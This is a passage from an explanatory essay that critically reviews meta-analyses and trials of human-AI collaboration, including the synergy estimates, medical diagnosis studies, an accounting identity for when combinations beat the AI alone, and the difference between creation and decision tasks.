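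The samples are also small for detecting the most important mistakes, which are eligible papers that the screening agent rejected. If 1% of the roughly 13,000 records it rejected were eligible, the analysis lost about 130 papers, nearly a third of the number it included. A random sample of 30 records would most likely contain none of them.

Finding no extraction errors in 30 papers is reassuring, but as many as one paper in ten, or about 42 of the 420, could still contain one. Such errors can be large. A common one in meta-analysis is to read a standard error as a standard deviation. With 40 people in a condition, the standard error is smaller by a factor of √40, or about 6.3, so a true g of 0.5 would be entered as 3.2. A few errors of this size would barely matter among 1,955 effect sizes, but they might among 171.

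The authors built the system they were checking, and two language models can agree about a paper while both misreading it. The authors acknowledge both points and call for larger independent audits. In such an audit, people with no stake in the system would need to judge a large sample, including many rejected papers, without first seeing the agents' decisions. The synergy estimate can be checked without an audit that large, because it rests on only 54 experiments and two careful readers could go through all of them by hand.

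*AutoAnalysis* is also a preprint, so it would not meet its own requirement of peer review. Its figures come from the data release of 26 October 2026, but the public dashboard changes whenever the agents add papers, so quoted estimates need a date.

### Which models did the experiments test?

Vaccaro and colleagues don't say which models the participants used. This is a serious gap, because "generative AI" can mean anything from early chatbots that often got simple facts wrong to systems that can do days of skilled work.

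The analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, and it takes time to run an experiment and get it through review. Most of the experiments therefore probably tested models that were at least a year old when the agents read the papers. GPT-6 Astra, which read the papers and extracted their results, only began to reach users in September 2026, so hardly any of the experiments can have tested a model as capable.

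Newer models could move the estimate in either direction. A better AI raises the combination's score by giving better advice, but it also scores higher alone, and the combination has to beat that score. If people follow only some of the better advice, augmentation (the gain over people alone) and the performance loss relative to the AI alone can both grow.

### Reviews from medicine

Medicine has studied this kind of collaboration for longer than most fields, and its reviews sound more optimistic, mainly because they usually assess whether AI helps clinicians without assessing how the AI would have done alone.

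In *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026) conducted a scoping review, which maps what researchers have studied without estimating an average effect. It covered 140 studies published between January 2015 and October 2025. They counted 121 of these, or 86%, as reporting positive findings, but rightly warn against treating this as a measure of effectiveness. Each study defined its own outcomes, some of which concerned whether users accepted the system. Also, 54 of the studies used surveys, interviews and similar methods rather than comparing clinicians' performance with and without AI.

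Studies that made a comparison usually used the clinician alone as the baseline. Of the 88 studies on diagnosis, 67 compared clinicians with and without AI, and 36 of those also reported the AI's own performance. The other 31 can't be used to test for synergy, which requires both baselines. Even for the 36, the review's tally only records whether the reported outcomes were favourable, so a combination that outperformed the clinician but performed worse than the AI could count as a positive finding. The 86% figure therefore neither supports nor contradicts the negative synergy estimates. Reanalysing the 36 studies to compare each combination with the better partner could provide more relevant evidence.

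Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, did pool results, but only from studies of language models. Their baseline was again people working without AI. They searched four databases up to June 2025 and found only ten eligible peer-reviewed studies. So few of these measured the same outcome that each pooled estimate is based on only two or three studies.

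For diagnostic accuracy, two studies gave a risk ratio of 1.59, meaning that clinicians with AI were right 1.59 times as often as those without it. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.08 to 32.74, or from about a twelfth as often to about 33 times as often. The interval seems to be this wide because there were only two studies, which can establish little when their true effects may differ. With two studies, an interval based on the t distribution extends 12.7 standard errors either side of the estimate, compared with about 2 when there are many studies.

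Scores that combined diagnosis with treatment decisions were 4.88 percentage points higher with AI, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 9.12. But the prediction interval, the range in which a new study's true effect would be expected to fall, ran from −31.65 to 41.42. Three studies of time showed an average difference of 0.4 minutes, with an interval extending more than four minutes in either direction. AI improved the quality of clinical documents, but factual errors, at rates of roughly 26% to 36%, undermined the gain.

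Wang and colleagues note that, in studies that also tested the AI alone, the combination did not always outperform it. This agrees with the larger meta-analyses, but it is not an estimate of synergy. Their pooled results are for augmentation, and they are too imprecise to confirm or challenge the 0.53 from AutoAnalysis.

Single trials that report scores for people alone, AI alone and the two together are more informative. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, clinicians diagnosed complex kidney cases from written descriptions, and an answer counted as correct if the right diagnosis was among their top three. Unaided clinicians were correct in 37.2% of cases, clinicians with AI suggestions in 57.5%, and OpenAI's GPT-5 alone in 77.1%. Clinicians did about 20 percentage points better with the suggestions but still scored almost 20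 points below the AI alone.

In the same trial, clinicians rarely abandoned a correct answer because of the AI. If the suggestions were about as accurate as GPT-5's own score, most of the shortfall against GPT-5 alone must have come from clinicians who kept a wrong answer, or changed to another wrong one, when the AI had the right one. GPT-5 scored 40 points higher than unaided clinicians, so in at least 40 of every hundred cases it was right and they were wrong. Clinicians gained about 20 points with its help, so they used at most roughly half of the available corrections. The control group had no other reference material to consult, which may have made the gain over unaided work larger than it would be in a hospital.

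Other trials differ in how much the clinicians gained, but the AI alone scored highest in each. An earlier trial by Goh and colleagues, as the nephrology paper summarises it, compared doctors who had a language model with doctors who had conventional resources. The two groups' scores differed by only 2 percentage points (interval −4 to 8), while the model alone scored 16 points higher than both.

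*From Tool to Teammate*, a trial with 70 clinicians, tested a design in which the clinician and the AI each made an independent assessment, and the AI then summarized where they agreed and disagreed. Accuracy was 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when the clinician went first, compared with 75% with traditional resources. The AI alone scored 90%, which was not significantly different from the combinations. This design may therefore have closed most of the gap, although a trial of this size could miss a real difference of 5 or 8 points.

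One medical review, by Liu and colleagues (*npj Artificial Intelligence*, 2025), does address synergy directly, using data from 52 studies in clinical settings. Its abstract, reproduced in HIFA's *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (2025), opens with the hope that people and machines together might achieve "1+1>2". According to Strong and colleagues' summary, AI can improve clinicians' performance, but combinations that outperform both the clinician and the AI are uncommon, and results vary with the clinician's expertise and how the two work together. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* adds that clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed the case to the other.

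Of the three medical reviews, the one that used the stricter baseline reached much the same conclusion as the two meta-analyses. That review isn't fully independent evidence, because the 2024 meta-analysis also included experiments with doctors and the two may share some studies.

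## Why does it matter which partner is stronger?

In the 2024 meta-analysis, the strongest moderator by a wide margin was which partner did better alone. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both, with a synergy estimate of g = 0.46 (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.66). When the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone, with an estimate of −0.54 (−0.71 to −0.37). The overall estimate of −0.23 averages this gain and loss, and it is negative largely because the AI was the better partner for about two-thirds of the effect sizes. Weighting the two estimates by those shares gives −0.21, close to the reported average.

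The two estimates use different baselines, however. Where people were stronger, the combination is compared with people alone, so synergy is the same as augmentation and the 0.46 is what the AI's input added to people's scores. Where the AI was stronger, the combination is compared with the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues found augmentation of 0.74 (0.63 to 0.85) in those experiments, so people gained more from AI there, even though the combination did worse on average than the AI alone.

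In those experiments, the combination scored on average between its two partners, 0.74 above people alone and 0.54 below the AI alone. If both gaps were in the same units, the AI would be 1.28 standard deviations ahead of people, and the combination would cover 58% of that distance. (This is rough, because each g has its own standard deviation.) For comparison, a person who kept every answer on which they and the AI agreed, and tossed a coin whenever only one of them was right, would have an expected score exactly halfway between their own score alone and the AI's. So where the AI was stronger, people seem to have done only a little better than coin tosses at choosing between their own answer and the AI's. Where people were stronger, the combination scored above people alone, whereas coin tosses would have left it below them.

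### What it takes to beat the AI

The invented experiment with scores of 70, 80 and 76 came down to a count of wrong AI answers corrected and right ones spoiled, and the same count works for any task with right and wrong answers. Cases in which the AI's answer and the final answer are both right count towards both A and T, so they cancel when we subtract one from the other. That leaves

T − A = (share of cases where the AI is wrong and the final answer is right) − (share where the AI is right and the final answer is wrong)

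This is an accounting identity, so it holds in any experiment, whatever the participants were thinking. The same subtraction for the person gives T − H, which is the share of cases in which a wrong first answer becomes right, minus the share in which a right first answer becomes wrong.

The identity also shows how selective people have to be. If they correct a fraction r of the AI's errors and overturn a fraction o of its correct answers, then

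T − A = (1 − A) × r − A × o

and the combination beats the AI only if r/o is greater than A/(1 − A). With an AI that is right 73% of the time, people must be about 2.75 times as likely to overrule a wrong answer as a right one. At 90% the ratio is 9, and at 95% it is 19. A better AI gives people fewer errors to correct and more correct answers to spoil.

### Hotel reviews and birds

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at deciding when to trust it. They illustrate this with *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023), in which 225 crowdworkers each judged 30 cases of one kind: hotel reviews that might be fake, satellite images or photographs of birds. The researchers simulated the AI and fixed its answers so that 22 of the 30 (73%) were right on every task. Seven of its eight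 errors fell in two groups of five cases each, such as pictures of two similar woodpeckers.

On the hotel reviews, people alone scored 55% and the combination 69%, or about 20.7 right out of 30. The AI alone got 22 right, so people overruled about 1.3 more of its correct answers than of its wrong ones. On the birds, people alone scored 81% and the combination 90%, or 27 right out of 30. The AI alone again got 22 right, so people must have corrected at least five of its eight errors.

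The hypothesis is plausible for bird identification. Someone who can tell the two woodpeckers apart can use the same skill to notice when the AI has confused them. But it is hard to check the AI's judgment of a review if you can barely tell a fake one from a real one yourself.

But the details make this experiment a poor illustration. Cabrera and colleagues had two groups of people work with the AI. One group saw only its answers. On cases of the two difficult types, the other group also saw a note stating how often the AI was right on that type. Judging by the reported differences between groups, the 69% and 90% seem to come from the people who saw the notes. Without notes, people with the AI did not do significantly better than people alone on either task, and on the woodpeckers they did significantly worse. They followed the AI even though they could have told the birds apart themselves.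 Synergy appeared once the researchers had told people where the AI was weak, so being better than the AI wasn't enough to produce it.

The people judging hotel reviews also saw notes, which are very useful on a task with two possible answers. If the AI is right only 20% of the time on some type of review, the best response is to give the opposite answer. A participant who knew nothing about reviews could have followed the AI on the 20 ordinary cases, reversed its answer on the other ten, and expected to get 26 of the 30 right, or 87%. The actual participants averaged 69%. Cabrera and colleagues think that participants didn't know whether to override the AI even when they knew it was probably wrong. If so, they fell short less because of their ability to judge reviews than because they didn't see how to use what they knew about the AI.

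The satellite images are a further test because people had their largest lead over the AI there, scoring about 90% alone. Cabrera and colleagues believe that these participants found and fixed the AI's errors without any notes, as the hypothesis predicts. Yet the AI did not significantly improve their accuracy, probably because people who make only three errors in 30 cases have little room to improve. None of these comparisons is precise, since each group had only about 25 people.

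### Too much trust or too little?

Researchers usually attribute poor results from combining people and AI to overreliance (accepting wrong AI answers) or underreliance (rejecting correct ones). *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026), a review of human and AI abilities, describes a mammography experiment in which radiologists' accuracy fell from roughly 80% to between 20% and 45% when a supposed AI suggested the wrong answer. Experience reduced the effect but didn't remove it. In another experiment described in the review, AI predictions didn't improve radiologists' average performance because the radiologists gave them too little weight.

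The identity shows that the consequences of these two errors depend on which partner is stronger. A person who accepts everything the AI proposes scores exactly A, so overreliance alone can't push a combination below a stronger AI. The combination falls below it only when people overturn more correct AI answers than they fix wrong ones, so some underreliance is always involved. Overreliance makes the result worse only by leaving fewer fixes to offset the overturned answers. When the person is stronger, some overreliance is always involved instead, because the combination falls below the person alone only if people give up their own correct answers.

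Simply trusting a stronger AI more would bring the combination up to A at most. To do better than A, a person needs some sign that the AI is wrong in a particular case. Cabrera and colleagues' notes were one source of such signs, and telling people the correct answer after each case might be another.

### Seven medical datasets

Most experiments don't record what participants would have answered without the AI, so researchers can't tell which errors participants would have made on their own. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, analysed seven medical datasets that do include these answers. In each, clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer, and then made a final decision. The AI was real in two datasets and simulated in five.

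The percentages below come from the authors' published counts of each sequence of right and wrong answers. The last two columns cover cases where either the clinician's first answer or the AI's was right, but not both.

| Dataset | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Together | Accepted correct advice after a wrong first answer | Accepted wrong advice after a right first answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
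| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 16% | 9% |
| Heart tracings (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% | 14% |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 37% | 15% |
| Endoscopy, small bowel | 78% | 81% | 80% | 34% | 15% |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 34% | 22% |
| Endoscopy, colorectal | 77% | 73% | 80% | 77% | 36% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 81% | 10% |

Synergy appeared in the last three datasets, the only ones in which clinicians outperformed the AI. This matches the 2024 pattern exactly, but there are only seven datasets and some of the margins are tiny. On the spinal X-rays, the clinicians had only three more correct answers than the AI out of 288. Using the higher of two such close averages as the baseline also introduces a statistical bias.

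Campagner and colleagues prove that, if the final answer never departs from one both partners gave, synergy requires two conditions. The first, which they call human correction, is that clinicians keep a right answer against wrong advice more often than they keep a wrong answer against right advice. The second, algorithmic correction, is that clinicians switch to the AI's answer more often when this fixes an error than when it creates one. When the AI is the stronger partner, human correction alone determines whether there is synergy, because under that assumption it is equivalent to T − A being positive. Algorithmic correction held in all seven datasets. Human correction failed in the four without synergy, narrowly on the small bowel (336 right answers kept against 350 wrong ones) and clearly on bleeding (410 against 649).

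Campagner and colleagues attribute these failures to a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. Margondai and colleagues describe an experiment that gives some evidence for such an effect. Recruiters with a better AI read applications less carefully and did worse than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one. But Campagner and colleagues' own counts fit the idea poorly. In the four datasets without synergy, clinicians gave up a right answer for wrong advice 169 times and kept a wrong answer against correct advice 1,339 times. When the AI was wrong and they had been right, they kept their answer in about 85% of cases or more. Their main error was relying on the AI too little. Asking for a diagnosis before showing the AI's answer may have encouraged this, since people can be reluctant to abandon a position they have just taken.

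The counts also don't support the explanation that the two partners fail on the same cases, leaving nothing to gain by combining them. In the four datasets without synergy, the clinician was right and the AI wrong in 9% to 14% of cases, so always choosing the better of the two answers would have beaten the AI by that many percentage points. In the three datasets with synergy, it would have beaten the clinicians by a similar amount, 10 to 16 points.

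### Do stronger people really choose better?

If Vaccaro and colleagues' hypothesis is right, clinicians in the datasets with synergy should have been better at telling good advice from bad. A simple measure is the difference between the last two columns of the table. On the X-rays, clinicians accepted correct advice 81% of the time and wrong advice 10% of the time, a difference of 71 percentage points. For colorectal lesions the difference was about 41 points. In the datasets without synergy it ranged from 7 to 27 points, so the evidence so far supports the hypothesis.

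The ulcerative colitis dataset does not. The difference there was only 11 points, smaller than in three of the four datasets without synergy. Clinicians accepted correct advice about as rarely as they did for the small bowel, and accepted wrong advice more often. Yet the ulcerative colitis result counts as synergy and the small-bowel result as a loss, because the combination had to beat the stronger partner, which was the clinicians for ulcerative colitis and the AI for the small bowel.

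An invented example shows how much the baseline alone can affect the result. Suppose people always accept 35% of correct advice when their own answer is wrong and 15% of wrong advice when their own answer is right, which is roughly what clinicians did in two of the endoscopy datasets. Suppose also that the person's errors are independent of the AI's, and that people keep any answer the AI agrees with.

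| In 100 cases | Person 80, AI 70 | Person 70, AI 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the AI is right | 14 | 24 |
| Only the person is right | 24 | 14 |
| Errors repaired by accepting advice | 4.9 | 8.4 |
| Right answers lost by accepting advice | 3.6 | 2.1 |
| Combined score | 81.3 | 76.3 |
| Compared with the better partner | +1.3 | −3.7 |
| Compared with the person alone | +1.3 | +6.3 |

People judge the AI's advice equally well in both columns. Even so, the combination shows synergy when the person is stronger and a loss when the AI is stronger, and augmentation is larger in the experiment with the loss. These are the three main features of the 2024 result. They occur because people who make the final decision mostly keep their own answers, which reduces performance only a little when they are the better partner but a lot when the AI is.

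This doesn't refute the hypothesis. In the example, the gain over the better partner is about a fifth of the augmentation that people get from a stronger AI (1.3 points versus 6.3). In the meta-analysis, it is more than half (0.46 versus 0.74). Standardised effects from different experiments aren't directly comparable with these percentages, but the contrast leaves open the possibility that stronger people were also more discerning. The 2024 data can't show how much each explanation contributes, because which partner scored higher determines both an experiment's group and the score its combination has to beat. To separate the explanations, researchers need to record people's first answers, as the medical studies did.

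### When the person has to describe the problem

In the experiments above, the AI received the case directly and the person decided what to do with its answer. People who consult a chatbot must first explain the case to it, and that step can also go wrong. In the randomised trial *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, published in *Nature Medicine*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 adults in the UK written descriptions of medical problems. They asked participants to name the conditions that might be responsible and choose among five courses of action, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups used a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they would normally use, mostly search engines and trusted health websites.

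When the researchers gave the descriptions directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models did so in less than 34.5% and 44.2% of cases, respectively. They did about as well as the control group at choosing a course of action but significantly worse at naming conditions, where the control group's odds of naming a relevant one were 1.76 times as high. Chatbot users therefore did worse on conditions than both the models alone and the control group, a much poorer outcome than the average in either meta-analysis. The control group had no chatbot but did have other help, so this isn't quite a comparison with the human alone.

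Some of the information was lost before users had anything to accept or reject. During the conversations, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of cases, depending on the model, which is about 26 percentage points below the 95% they reached alone. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that 16 began with an incomplete description of the symptoms. In seven of those, the user added more later. The models also made errors of their own, such as giving opposite advice to two users who described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words.

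Users lost at least another 34 points between the conversation and the final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Users listed 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so they were hardly better than chance at picking the right suggestions. People also selected poorly in the decision experiments, and these users probably had little medical knowledge to guide them.

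The identity still holds here, but its interpretation changes. T − A compares the user's answer with what the model would have answered from the full description, an answer the user may never have seen. Users often didn't receive good advice, so a large loss doesn't mean that they rejected it. When the researchers replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient, this simulated user named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases. A good deal of the loss with real people was therefore not an inevitable result of having a conversation.

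The size of the gap may also be partly due to the scoring. An answer counted as correct if it included one matching condition, so longer lists had a better chance. Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, with models that are now far behind the best ones. A newer chatbot might get the missing symptoms by asking better questions, though it would probably also score higher alone.

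### Does the pattern hold for generative AI?

In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro and colleagues again found that relative ability mattered. Among the experiments that tested the AI alone, combinations outperformed people by a wide margin when the AI was stronger, but not when people were (p = 0.007 for the difference). The AI's lead was concentrated in decision tasks.

Their text reports this result only for augmentation, but augmentation and synergy are the same when people are the stronger partner, so the result also bears on synergy. In 2024, combinations in that situation beat the better partner by 0.46. With generative AI, the advantage was not large, and there may have been none. This evidence is limited, because people can have been the stronger partner in only some of the 54 experiments that tested the AI alone. Still, it is a reason not to assume from the 2024 finding that a combination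 will show synergy whenever the person is better than the AI.

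## Do creation tasks gain where decision tasks lose?

The data in the 2024 meta-analysis give much stronger evidence that people and AI often do badly together on decisions than that they often do well together on creative work. The press release for the study made both claims.

On decision tasks, where participants chose among fixed options or gave a number, people and AI together performed worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.27, 95% confidence interval −0.44 to −0.10, 336 effect sizes). On creation tasks, where participants produced something open-ended such as a summary, the estimate was positive (g = 0.19, 95% confidence interval −0.09 to 0.48), but it comes from only 34 effect sizes and is not statistically significant (p = 0.18). The difference between the two task types is significant (p = 0.006).

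### A significant difference without a significant gain

These two results are compatible because one test compares creation tasks with decision tasks and the other compares creation tasks with zero. The creation estimate of 0.19 has a standard error of about 0.14, so it is only 1.35 standard errors above zero. The creation and decision estimates are 0.46 apart. The decision estimate has a standard error of about 0.084, so the standard error of the difference is √(0.14² + 0.084²), or about 0.164. The difference is 2.8 standard errors, well above the usual threshold of about 2.

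We have good evidence that, relative to the better partner alone, human-AI combinations did better on creation tasks than on decision tasks. It is unclear whether they beat the better partner on creation tasks, because the interval runs from a small loss to a gain of almost half a standard deviation.

MIT Sloan's press release blurred this by saying that on many creative tasks, combinations were "often better than the best of humans or AI working independently". That may be true of many individual results, but most readers will take it as a claim about the average. Vaccaro and colleagues are more careful in the paper, although they suggest the gain missed significance because there were so few effect sizes. That explanation assumes the gain is real, but with so few, an estimate of 0.19 could also easily turn up when the true average is zero.

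The evidence for the difference itself is also a little weaker than p = 0.006 suggests, because the team tested a dozen moderators. If none of them mattered, at least one would still have a p-value that low about 7% of the time. But task type was one of the moderators they had preregistered.

### Summaries and code

The press release gives summarising social media posts as an example of a task on which combinations did well. But in the summarisation experiment by Lai and colleagues, which Vaccaro and colleagues describe in their supplement, people scored 5.8 out of 7 for quality when they wrote summaries alone and 5.5 when they edited the AI's summaries. The AI alone scored 4.7. The 2024 averages would lead us to expect the combination to gain, both because this was a creation task and because people outperformed the AI when each worked alone. Editing may have saved time, which the quality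 scores don't measure.

Writing code is also a creation task. Weisz, Muller and colleagues (2022), in *Better Together?*, asked 32 software engineers to translate two data structures from Java into Python, one without AI help and one with help from TransCoder, a model that translates correctly between 30% and 70% of the time, depending on the languages and the number of attempts it can make. Engineers made fewer errors with its imperfect translations than without them. They also reviewed code where they would otherwise have written it. Seeing five translations instead of one changed how they worked more than seeing better translations did.

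Engineers working with AI show augmentation when they make fewer errors than unaided engineers, but even augmentation is not guaranteed in creative work. Weisz and colleagues list several earlier experiments with less encouraging results. In one, people restoring images with a generative model did no better than the model alone. In another, raters found advertising slogans that people wrote with a model's suggestions less creative than slogans people wrote by themselves.

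### Why might creation tasks do better?

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creation tasks mix inspired and routine work. Making an image takes an idea of what it should look like, then a lot of filling in detail. Writing a report takes knowledge that the author has and the AI lacks, but also boilerplate. People can supply the idea or the knowledge and leave the routine work to the AI. In most of the decision experiments, by contrast, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then picked an answer.

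Another reason to expect a difference like this is that a person and an AI can combine parts of their work on creation tasks. A writer can keep the structure of an AI's draft, replace its weak opening and end up with something better than either would have written alone. On yes-or-no questions, a combination can gain only by choosing well between the partners' answers.

Adding AI improved on people alone by 0.52 on creation tasks and 0.65 on decision tasks, a difference that wasn't significant. If AI were especially useful for the routine parts of creation, we would expect a larger gain on creation tasks. The combination did outperform the AI alone by more on creation tasks (1.07) than on decision tasks (0.22). The simplest explanation is that the AI in the creation experiments was weak, and so easier to outperform.

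The supplement also breaks the results down by the kind of answer participants gave, which makes the pattern clearer.

| Kind of answer | Effect sizes | g against the better partner | g against people alone | g against the AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A number | 24 | −0.81 (−1.20 to −0.43) | 0.91 | −0.77 |
| One of two options | 132 | −0.53 (−0.76 to −0.31) | 0.56 | −0.17 |
| One of several categories | 180 | 0.11 (−0.17 to 0.39) | 0.70 | 0.87 |
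| Open response | 34 | 0.19 (−0.09 to 0.48) | 0.52 | 1.06 |

The first three rows are all decision tasks, but the average loss on decision tasks comes from yes-or-no questions and numerical estimates. When participants chose among several categories (the third row), people and AI together did about as well as the better of the two alone, which is much closer to the result for creation tasks than to the results for the other two decision tasks.

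Subtracting the last column from the one before it shows roughly how far the AI alone was ahead of people. The AI was ahead by about 1.7 for numbers and 0.7 for two options, and behind by about 0.2 for several categories and 0.5 for open responses. The further ahead the AI was, the worse the combination did against the better partner.

Synergy also varied with the type of data participants worked with (p < 0.001). Combinations did worst on numerical data, with a synergy estimate of −1.08, and about matched the better of the two alone on images, with an estimate of 0.07. On numerical data, the estimate against the AI alone was almost the same (−1.05), so the AI must have outperformed people nearly every time.

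Relative ability could account for the whole difference between creation and decision tasks. Suppose that the synergy averages for the full sample, 0.46 where people were stronger and −0.54 where the AI was, apply equally to both types of task. Creation tasks would then average 0.19 if people were stronger for 73% of the effect sizes, and decision tasks would average −0.27 if people were stronger for 27%. With those shares, people would be stronger for about 116 effect sizes in all, close to the actual number of 121. The published averages can therefore be explained without an effect of task type, though this doesn't rule one out. Anyone could check this in the public data by comparing creation and decision tasks where the same partner was stronger.

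Creation and decision experiments also differed in the kind of AI they used. Synergy averaged −0.59 for "shallow" models, which are simpler statistical models, and −0.02 for deep learning models. A shallow model can predict loan repayment but can't write a decent summary, so the creation experiments presumably used deep learning. Creation tasks averaged 0.21 higher than deep learning models overall, less than half of the 0.46 difference between creation and decision tasks.

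### How do researchers score open-ended work?

Most decision tasks have a right answer, so researchers can count how often people give it. Some creation tasks are similar. For example, a programmer can run tests on code. But someone has to judge a story or a business idea, and the result can depend on who judges and what they are judging.

*Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 28 studies in which the judges included experts, laypeople, the participants themselves and AI models. Some judges rated overall creativity, and others rated originality or novelty. Other studies used software that turns each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings, and measures how far apart the lists are. This method is inexpensive and consistent, but it can give a high score to an unusual idea whether or not the idea would work.

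Disagreement among human judges lowers the observed g because it spreads the scores out, which makes a difference between two groups smaller in standard deviations. In *Partnering with Generative AI* (Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel, 2025), four people from a large carmaker's innovation department rated ideas for reusing parts of a car. The reliability of their average rating was 0.60, where 1 would be perfect. By the usual formula, the observed effect is the true effect times the square root of the reliability, so a true effect of 0.71 would appear as 0.55.

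Noise like this shrinks losses as well as gains. It could help explain why the creation experiments show no clear loss, but it can't explain why their average is positive. Decision tasks can have the same problem, because accuracy scores based on only a few cases are also noisy.

### What happened with generative AI?

If creation tasks looked good in 2024 because the AI was weak, their advantage should fade as AI gets better at creating. *AutoAnalysis* offers a partial test. In its newer experiments, people alone and AI alone performed about equally on creation tasks. The AI outperformed people on decision tasks, which is also where a stronger AI brought extra augmentation. This is the opposite of what we would expect if generative AI were especially helpful for creation tasks.

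Vaccaro and colleagues discuss an association between synergy and dividing the work between people and AI, but they don't report a difference in synergy between creation and decision tasks. With only 54 experiments that tested the AI alone, they could easily have missed a moderate difference. Still, the 2024 finding was the main quantitative reason to expect synergy in creative work, and the update doesn't clearly support it.

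Holzner and colleagues looked at creative tasks only, in studies available by May 2025. They made three comparisons:

| Comparison | Effect sizes | g |
|---|---|---|
| Creativity: AI alone against people alone | 100 | −0.05 (−0.26 to 0.16) |
| Creativity: people with AI against people alone | 21 | 0.27 (0.02 to 0.53) |
| Diversity of ideas: people with AI against people alone | 6 | −0.86 (−1.33 to −0.40) |

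Holzner and colleagues did not pool comparisons between people with AI and the AI alone, so they have no estimate of synergy. Subtracting their other estimates is not a reliable substitute. It would put people with AI about 0.3 ahead of the AI alone, because people with AI beat people by 0.27 and AI roughly equals people. But those two figures come from different sets of studies, and the comparison of AI with people is weak. Of its 100 effect sizes, 52 come from a single paper, and Holzner and colleagues treated them as independent. They also found a lopsided pattern in the results that can indicate missing studies. When they used a standard method to fill in the studies that might be missing, the estimate moved from −0.05 to +0.36 in favour of AI, which would put the AI alone slightly ahead of people with AI.

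Results also differed widely between tasks. The AI did much better than people at thinking of unusual uses for everyday objects (0.86), a common test of creativity, but much worse at creative writing (−0.72). Because people were better than the AI at creative writing, any improvement on their own scores would count as synergy. Yet writers with AI did hardly better than writers without it (0.05, interval −0.41 to 0.51). The clearest gain was in thinking up products (0.74). Laypeople gained 0.65 from AI, while academics and business people gained nothing measurable. Most of the models were versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 or older systems, so current models could give different results.

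The loss of diversity is large, although the estimate comes from only four studies, and neither of the two larger meta-analyses pools diversity as a separate outcome. People who used AI came up with ideas that were more like one another's. Average quality can rise even so, because each person may still have had a better idea than they would have had alone. The loss matters a great deal to a company that collects a thousand ideas to pick one, because it gains little from more good variations on an idea it already has.

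Maier and colleagues tested whether this loss depends on how people work with the AI. They asked 486 people to think of new uses for car features such as cameras and sensors, and randomly assigned them to work alone or in one of four ways with GPT-4.1. One group used an ordinary chatbot. A second gave the AI an idea of up to ten words and had it write a fuller version, which they could edit. A third got suggestions for improving their idea, and a fourth got ideas from other fields, followed by questions that prompted them to develop one themselves.

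| How people worked | Quality of ideas | Diversity of ideas | Feeling of ownership (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 2.68 | 0.343 | 6.11 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 2.70 | 0.378 | 4.99 |
| AI made suggestions | 2.78 | 0.333 | 5.24 |
| AI asked questions | 2.96 | 0.379 | 5.71 |
| AI rewrote the idea | 3.11 | 0.309 | 5.03 |

Only the last two groups had significantly better ideas than people working alone. The AI's rewriting reduced diversity but its questions didn't, so using AI doesn't inevitably make ideas less diverse.

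Maier and colleagues didn't test GPT-4.1 alone, so this is evidence about augmentation. But the rewriting group came fairly close to an AI-only condition. In 90% of a sample of 20 conversations from that group, the participant accepted the AI's version without developing it further. People who answered questions put in far more thought, and their ideas scored 0.15 points lower, or about 0.2 standard deviations. With about 100 people per group, that difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the extra human work produced higher-rated ideas than giving a capable model a short prompt.

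In a second experiment, with 640 people, the measured effect of rewriting depended on the choice of score. Participants invented products for university students, and students rated the ideas. Both questions and rewriting raised the quality ratings by about half a standard deviation compared with people working alone. But when raters scored how likely they would be to buy the products, the rewritten ideas averaged 2.24, the unaided ones 2.34 and those from the question group 2.51. Maier and colleagues write that the higher quality in both groups carried over into intention to buy, but their averages show this only for the question group. A meta-analysis would record a medium-sized gain from rewriting if it used the quality ratings, but a small loss if it used intention to buy.

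## Do explanations, feedback or divided work change the result?

Many researchers have tried to improve combinations of people and AI by changing what people see beside the AI's answer. An explanation tells them how the system reached its answer, for instance by highlighting the words that made a hotel review look fake. A confidence display tells them how sure the system is. Either should help people decide when to follow the AI, but neither made a significant difference in the 2024 meta-analysis. The supplement by Vaccaro and colleagues gives these estimates:

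| What people saw | Effect sizes | g against the better partner | g against people alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | 142 | −0.25 (−0.43 to −0.06) | 0.62 |
| No explanation | 228 | −0.21 (−0.41 to −0.01) | 0.65 |
| AI's confidence | 101 | −0.12 (−0.31 to 0.07) | 0.59 |
| No confidence | 269 | −0.29 (−0.50 to −0.08) | 0.66 |

Vaccaro and colleagues concluded that researchers "may wish to de-emphasize" the study of explanations and focus instead on the significant moderators, which they listed as relative ability, task type and the division of labour between people and AI. But division of labour wasn't a significant moderator either, so they gave different advice about two factors with the same result.

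The estimates are also too imprecise to rule out useful effects. The two confidence estimates differ by 0.17, and treating them as independent gives a 95% interval of about −0.11 to 0.45. The top of that range is about as large as the difference between creation and decision tasks. For explanations, the difference is −0.04, with an interval of about −0.31 to 0.23.

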